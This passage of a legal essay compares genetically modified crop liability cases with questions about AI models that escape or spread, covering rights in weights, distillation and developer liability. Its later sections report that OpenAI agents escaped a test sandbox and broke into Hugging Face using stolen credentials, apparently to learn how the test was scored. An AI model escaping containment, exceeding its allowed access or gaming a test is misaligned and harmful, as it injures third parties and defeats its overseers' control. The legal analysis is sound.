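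Viptera is the hardest of the three to reconcile with *Hoffman*. Syngenta had every American approval it needed when it began selling the corn for the 2011 season, but China had not approved it and started turning away shipments in late 2013. Farmers argued that losing this market had lowered the price of all American corn, including corn from farms that had never planted Viptera. Syngenta replied that this was pure economic loss, but in 2015 Judge John Lungstrum, in Kansas, let the negligence claims proceed. He accepted that a seed company could owe other corn farmers a duty of care in deciding when and how to sell a crop. A jury awarded Kansas farmers $217.7 million in 2017, and Syngenta then settled the claims nationwide.

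A settlement creates no precedent, and a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger verdict. But Viptera shows that neither domestic approval nor the absence of physical mixing on the claimant's farm guarantees that a developer will avoid liability. The same corn led to a proposed class action against Syngenta by an Ontario farm. The law firm Miller Thomson (2019) reported that a judge had struck out the case because it disclosed no reasonable claim. Later in 2019, the Ontario Court of Appeal revived part of it, holding that the farm could argue that Syngenta had been negligent in selling the corn too early. *Hoffman* may therefore not settle how Canadian law treats market losses.

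### $660, and a promise not to sue

The Schmeisers also tried to make Monsanto pay for stray plants. In 2005 Percy's wife, Louise, sought $140 for removing unwanted canola from her organic garden and a nearby shelterbelt. A judge dismissed her claim for lack of proof, as The Western Producer's *Schmeisers lose again to Monsanto in GM case* reported.

The same year, Schmeiser found more Roundup Ready canola in one of his fields. Monsanto offered to remove it for free if he signed a release limiting what he could say about the arrangement. He refused, had the plants removed himself and billed the company $660. When Monsanto did not pay, he sued in small claims court, and in March 2008 the company settled for the full amount without requiring the release. The payment was not a legal admission of responsibility, though Schmeiser presented it as one.

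Farmers with stray plants also worried that Monsanto might sue them. The Canadian majority had left an innocent farmer to rebut a presumption of use, which was difficult for anyone who could not afford a trial. In the United States, a group of organic farmers, seed sellers and their associations asked the courts to declare that Monsanto could not enforce its patents against them. The federal appeals court for patent cases rejected the request in *Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association v. Monsanto* (2013) because there was no threat of a lawsuit and therefore no dispute to decide. Monsanto had assured the court that it would not sue farmers whose crops accidentally contained traces of its genes, and the judges held that this assurance was binding, which gave the group much of what it wanted.

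Monsanto's promise not to sue farmers over accidental contamination covers only traces, which the court in Organic Seed Growers v. Monsanto took to mean roughly 1% of a crop. It assumed, without deciding, that a farmer who used or sold windblown seed might infringe even without meaning to benefit from it. The ruling did not compensate farmers for buffer strips, testing or lost sales.

### Should the owner of the patent pay?

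Monsanto could collect a fee for every acre of its canola, and *Hoffman* suggested that the company owed nothing when the plants turned up on someone else's land. Jeremy de Beer, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to this combination in *The Rights and Responsibilities of Biotech Patent Owners* (2007). He argues that patent owners use the language of property to expand their rights, but "the tune suddenly changes" when anyone mentions the liabilities that normally come with ownership.

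*Schmeiser* lends this some support, because the trial judge relied on Monsanto's control over its growers when he held that the company had not given up its patent rights. In *Hoffman*, the developers benefited from the finding that they did not control the canola once farmers had planted it. The two rulings are legally consistent, because a patent does not put its owner in possession of every plant. But a company that can forbid its customers to save seed can also require them to leave a gap beside an organic farm. Kym notes that many seed agreements already require growers to limit cross-pollination.

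Black and Wishart (2008), in *Containing the GMO Genie*, propose applying the old tort of cattle trespass to engineered crops. Under that tort, someone who keeps livestock is liable when the animals stray and do damage, even if he was not careless. Black and Wishart describe engineered canola as the next generation of livestock. They argue that biotechnology companies should pay for the harm it does when it escapes, because they release it knowing this may happen.

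Canola spreads somewhat as cattle stray, but the legal analogy is weaker. The person who keeps a stray cow is liable for it, and Monsanto does not keep the canola in its customers' fields. Courts would have to extend cattle trespass from the keeper of a living thing to the holder of a patent on part of it, and little in *Hoffman* suggests that they would.

Others reply that it is better to hold the grower responsible. He decides which field to plant, how far to stay from the boundary and how to harvest, while the seed company may know nothing about the farm next door. Smyth and Kershen add that a farmer who earns a premium by promising a pure crop has traditionally borne the cost of keeping it pure. That rule is fair to farmers who knew the risk when they made the promise, but it is harder on organic farmers who were already selling canola when the engineered kind arrived and made their promise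 more expensive to keep.

Developers can also point out that regulators approved the release, which is a strong answer to the charge that a crop is dangerous but a weak one to a claim for lost markets. Perry and Karky's *Agriculture Under Threat* lists what Canadian regulators assess before an unconfined release: whether the plant could become a weed or a pest, whether its genes could reach wild relatives, and whether it could harm other species or biodiversity. The list does not include whether foreign buyers will accept the harvest. Canada approved an engineered flax called Triffid in 1996 and withdrew it in 2001, partly because Europe did not want it. When its genes turned up in Germany in 2009, the disruption cost an estimated $29 million over two years.

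The best answer may depend on whose decision caused the loss. Monsanto had no part in Baxter's decision to swathe his canola beside an organic farm. But Syngenta, unlike any individual grower, could have kept Viptera off the market until China approved it.

Under section 36a of Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, a farmer who grows an engineered crop is liable if it spreads and a neighbour can no longer sell his harvest as he intended. According to Farming Monthly, the grower must pay even if he followed every rule. If nobody can identify the source, all the growers of engineered crops in the area who could have caused the loss are jointly liable, so the neighbour does not have to trace pollen to a particular field. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld it. German law thus compensates the kind of loss for which the Marshes recovered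 nothing, but it makes the farmer who grew the engineered crop pay, rather than the patent owner.

Denmark chose a compensation fund in 2004. Growers of engineered crops were to pay 100 kroner per hectare (about US$16 at the time), and the state would compensate a nearby farmer whose crop contained more engineered material than European labelling rules allowed. When Smyth and Kershen described the scheme in 2006, it had received no claims, because nobody in Denmark was growing engineered crops commercially. Kym recommends that Canadian provinces set up similar funds, paid for by a tax on those who profit from engineered seed.

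## What does the case show about AI models that spread or act beyond their maker's control?

No prominent argument about AI appears to rest on *Schmeiser*, though the case might seem a natural precedent for models that spread beyond the company that built them, since AI software is far easier to copy than canola. The closest developed argument, in Burk's *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine* (2021), relies on *Bowman*, the American soybean case.

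### Burk: somebody always starts the machine

Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, was answering commentators who worried that an AI system might infringe a patent by itself. Because direct infringement doesn't require intent, they feared that courts would have to treat the machine as the infringer or hold a person liable for results nobody could have predicted.

Burk replied that patent law had already met this problem in biology. Living things reproduce and mutate, and their offspring may fall within somebody's patent, but courts look for a responsible person rather than treating the organism as an infringer. In *Bowman* that was the farmer, who had planted and tended the beans. Burk thought the same would hold for AI systems, because they "do not train themselves", do not supply their own electricity and produce nothing until a human starts them. He compared them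 to robots on a car assembly line, which seem autonomous only if one ignores the people who designed and programmed them. On this view, a person can infringe by switching on a device, even if its output is unexpected.

Burk wrote that "there is simply no infringer" where no human is involved, as when a wild organism mutates into a patented form. He was less sure about the cases in between. If someone gave Bowman patented seeds and the wind scattered them across his field, Burk thought Bowman might no longer be the proximate cause of the new plants, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold him responsible. He conceded that patent law has no theory of how far back in the chain of causes a court should look.

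When plants arrived on the wind, the Canadian majority focused less on what had started the growth than on what the farmer did once he had the plants, and they presumed that a business possessing a patented thing was using it. Their approach might suit some AI cases better than Burk's. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, installs a patented program on a company's server while doing an unrelated job. Under Burk's approach, a court would have to decide whether the person who started the agent was close enough to the installation, whereas under the Canadian approach it could ask whether the company deleted the program on finding it or kept it ready to run. This extrapolates from a case about plants and applies only if someone holds a patent on the program.

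### How the premise has aged

Burk wrote in 2021 that there was "no serious prospect" of machines with general cognitive abilities. His narrower premise, that AI does nothing unless a human initiates it, has held up better, but it is no longer enough to support his argument.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and attacked another company. People at OpenAI had started the test, so the premise was literally true. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that agents had already been escaping and misusing other organisations' resources in the weeks before the attack. It also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when the victim told it, days after the attack. An agent on someone else's computer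 still needs electricity, but whoever pays for the electricity may not know that the agent exists. Bonta adds that AI developers are trying to get models to build the next generation of models. If they succeed, that would weaken Burk's point that models do not train themselves.

Burk's argument is weaker where it moves from starting a machine to being responsible for everything it does. He says that whoever deploys an AI system surely intends "some output within a particular field". That is true of a drug-design system that proposes an unexpected molecule, but not of an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a real company. *Bowman* does not resolve this problem, because Justice Kagan left open the question of copying outside the buyer's control.

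A related question is who owns an agent that another agent has created without being told to. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody does. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, disagrees and draws on accession, the property rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with, so the owner of a cow owns her calf and the owner of the soil owns the crop.

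In Fagan's example, a company called Parent builds an AI tool to find gaps between existing inventions and tells it to make a profit. The tool sets up its own business and keeps the proceeds. Fagan would give the business to Parent, because the tool could have done nothing without Parent's original work. If an agent runs on a large cloud provider's servers and nobody can trace it to its maker, he would generally give it to the first person who gains access to it and takes control. He suggests bounties for agents that are not worth capturing. His main worry is that unowned agents would pay no tax and undercut people and businesses that do.

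Fagan concedes that AI agents don't fit neatly into any of the old categories, because a calf depends on its mother and a crop on its soil, while an agent can run indefinitely, far from its creator. Schmeiser's stray-bull argument was a form of accession, and it failed because owning the plants was no defence to patent infringement. Similarly, deciding who owns a spawned agent would not settle who may stop other people from copying it.

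### What could a developer assert over a copied model?

Monsanto won because it had patented the gene and the cell. An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American developers have strong rights in model weights or in the text and images that models produce. Copyright protects expression, and a court could regard weights as purely functional. Developers generally claim no ownership of the output, and some assign any rights that may exist to the user, but their terms of use forbid the user from using it to build a competing model.

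Contracts may not fill the gap, because some American courts refuse to enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Terms that restrict competition may also conflict with antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley found that, apart from suspending some accounts, no developer had tried to enforce its terms by seeking money or a court order. They thought this was probably because the legal case was uncertain, since the companies could easily afford the lawyers. They see some benefit in the result, because strong private restrictions would hamper honest research and competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

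A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a user posts a model's answers online, a competitor can train on them without having accepted any terms. Justice Arbour's dissent would have left Monsanto in much the same position against Schmeiser, who had signed nothing. Monsanto avoided this because the majority let it enforce its patent against him. An AI developer without a patent or copyright has no such right against the competitor.

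Developers can seek patents on AI systems, but a patent requires the inventor to disclose how the invention works. Burk suggests that if nobody can adequately describe a model in words, its developer could deposit a working copy in a public repository, perhaps with the training data, as inventors already do with cell lines. This would not suit a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret. A patent also applies only in the country that grants it, so a competitor elsewhere could study the deposited model and run it.

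Much may depend on these gaps in the dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. The accusation therefore does not establish that the six companies infringed any rights. A developer suing one of them would first need to show that the company had accepted the developer's terms or obtained the outputs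 unlawfully.

### Three kinds of copy, compared with canola

Neither Burk nor Henderson and Lemley compare AI models with Schmeiser's canola, so the comparison here is only an analogy. People often describe three different situations as copying a model.

| Situation | What the new holder has | Nearest canola equivalent | Developer's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | An exact copy | Saved seed containing the patented gene | Without a patent, the claim depends on how the holder got the copy |
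| Distilled model | Similar behaviour from different weights | Canola made resistant without Monsanto's gene | The new model contains none of the original's weights |
| Openly released weights | An exact copy that the developer offered to the public | Seed sold under Monsanto's agreement | The licence may have no copyright behind it |

Stolen weights look most like the seed in Schmeiser's pickup, because every copy carries the valuable part intact. Monsanto won even though it had withdrawn its allegation that Schmeiser improperly acquired the seed, because a patent owner can object to later use of an invention however the user got it. A developer whose weights are stolen, by contrast, would probably rely on trade secret law, which protects confidential business information against people who take it improperly or know that someone else did. That law works well against the thief but less well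 against a stranger who innocently downloads the weights after the thief has posted them online. The stranger resembles a farmer whose canola blew in from elsewhere, but if he runs the model for profit, the developer may lack the patent right that Monsanto used against Schmeiser.

A distilled model is more like canola that a rival breeder has made resistant to Roundup with a different gene. Monsanto's patent would not have covered that gene, and under *Steelhead* sharing an invention's benefits is not enough to infringe, so *Schmeiser* only weakly supports treating distillation as theft. The analogy understates what the distiller takes, though, because distillation requires the original model to produce large amounts of training material, whereas the breeder needs to know only that resistance is possible.

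When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it distributes the copies itself, as Monsanto did when it sold seed. Monsanto kept its rights in a plant it could not contain partly because it monitored its growers and removed stray plants. The developer can do little monitoring and cannot recall the copies. Its licence is also weaker than Monsanto's agreement with growers. Henderson and Lemley think a traditional open-source licence means little if there is no copyright to license. Even if the licence is a valid contract with the person who downloads the weights, someone who gets a copy from that person may not have agreed to any terms.

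### The break-in at Hugging Face

A developer with few rights over a model may still have to pay for what the model does. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 raises this issue. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, when they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

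Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, the attack was not part of the exercise OpenAI had set. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

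Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Like Burk, he focuses on the people behind the machine. He alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively, deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and tested the experimental models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

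Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before July bear more directly on what OpenAI should have foreseen than the larger figure does, because only losses of control before the attack could have warned the company that one was coming.

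OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it could also help California, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable if every major laboratory has identified it.

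In the suit, Bonta alleges unlawful business practices and misleading assurances about safety under California's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares, whereas the private nuisance claims in the crop cases concerned particular farmers' land. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders could matter much more to the company.

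*Schmeiser* has no bearing on whether these claims should succeed. Schmeiser's infringement did not depend on whether he had been careless or could have foreseen any harm. The California case is about what OpenAI should have expected its models to do and whether it took adequate precautions. Nobody in that case disputes OpenAI's right to use its own models, and whether it holds patents on the agents would not affect either question.

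The crop cases on liability are a closer match, particularly *Hoffman*, which distinguished an approved product that a company sells from something that escapes its control. Officials have described the OpenAI incident in both ways. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, while Bonta describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. If Bonta's account is right, the incident was more like engineered seed blowing out of a test plot than seed sold to farmers. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the seed seller, and could argue, as Monsanto and Bayer did, that it no longer controls what other people do with them.

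### Would a careful developer also have to pay?

If a company takes every reasonable precaution and still loses control of an agent, a victim in Canada might recover nothing. The law firm Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains that Canadian product liability depends on negligence, so a claimant must connect the harm to carelessness by the designer, manufacturer or seller. Courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable and what the company did to prevent it. A company in Hugging Face's position would have one advantage over the organic farmers in *Hoffman*, because it would be an identifiable victim whose own systems the agents had entered. A court would therefore have less reason to fear claims from an indeterminate class.

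Fagan raises the alternative of making the developer strictly liable. The argument for it is that the developer chose to build and run the system, while the victim had no say. The argument against it is that a developer would have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage useful work as well as reckless testing.

American legislators are considering a change of this kind. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December it had become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against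 third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It is not law, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

The rule's effect on the outcome would depend on its final wording. If a developer could avoid liability by proving it took reasonable care, the parties would still argue about foreseeability and safeguards, though the burden of proof might shift. Without that defence, a victim would need to show only that the model caused the harm.

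Other proposals address the same gap. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles outsiders face in suing AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived calls for legislation there, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate extends to harm during testing, before a company releases a product.

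Any rule that makes the developer pay would be hard to apply to a model with openly released weights. One company may train the model and publish it, a second may remove its safeguards, and a third may run it as an agent that attacks somebody. The crop cases suggest asking which of them made the decision that caused the harm. The company that published the weights might resemble Syngenta, which chose when to sell its corn, if it could easily have foreseen that someone would remove the safeguards. Otherwise, it might be more like Monsanto, which had no say in Michael Baxter's harvest.
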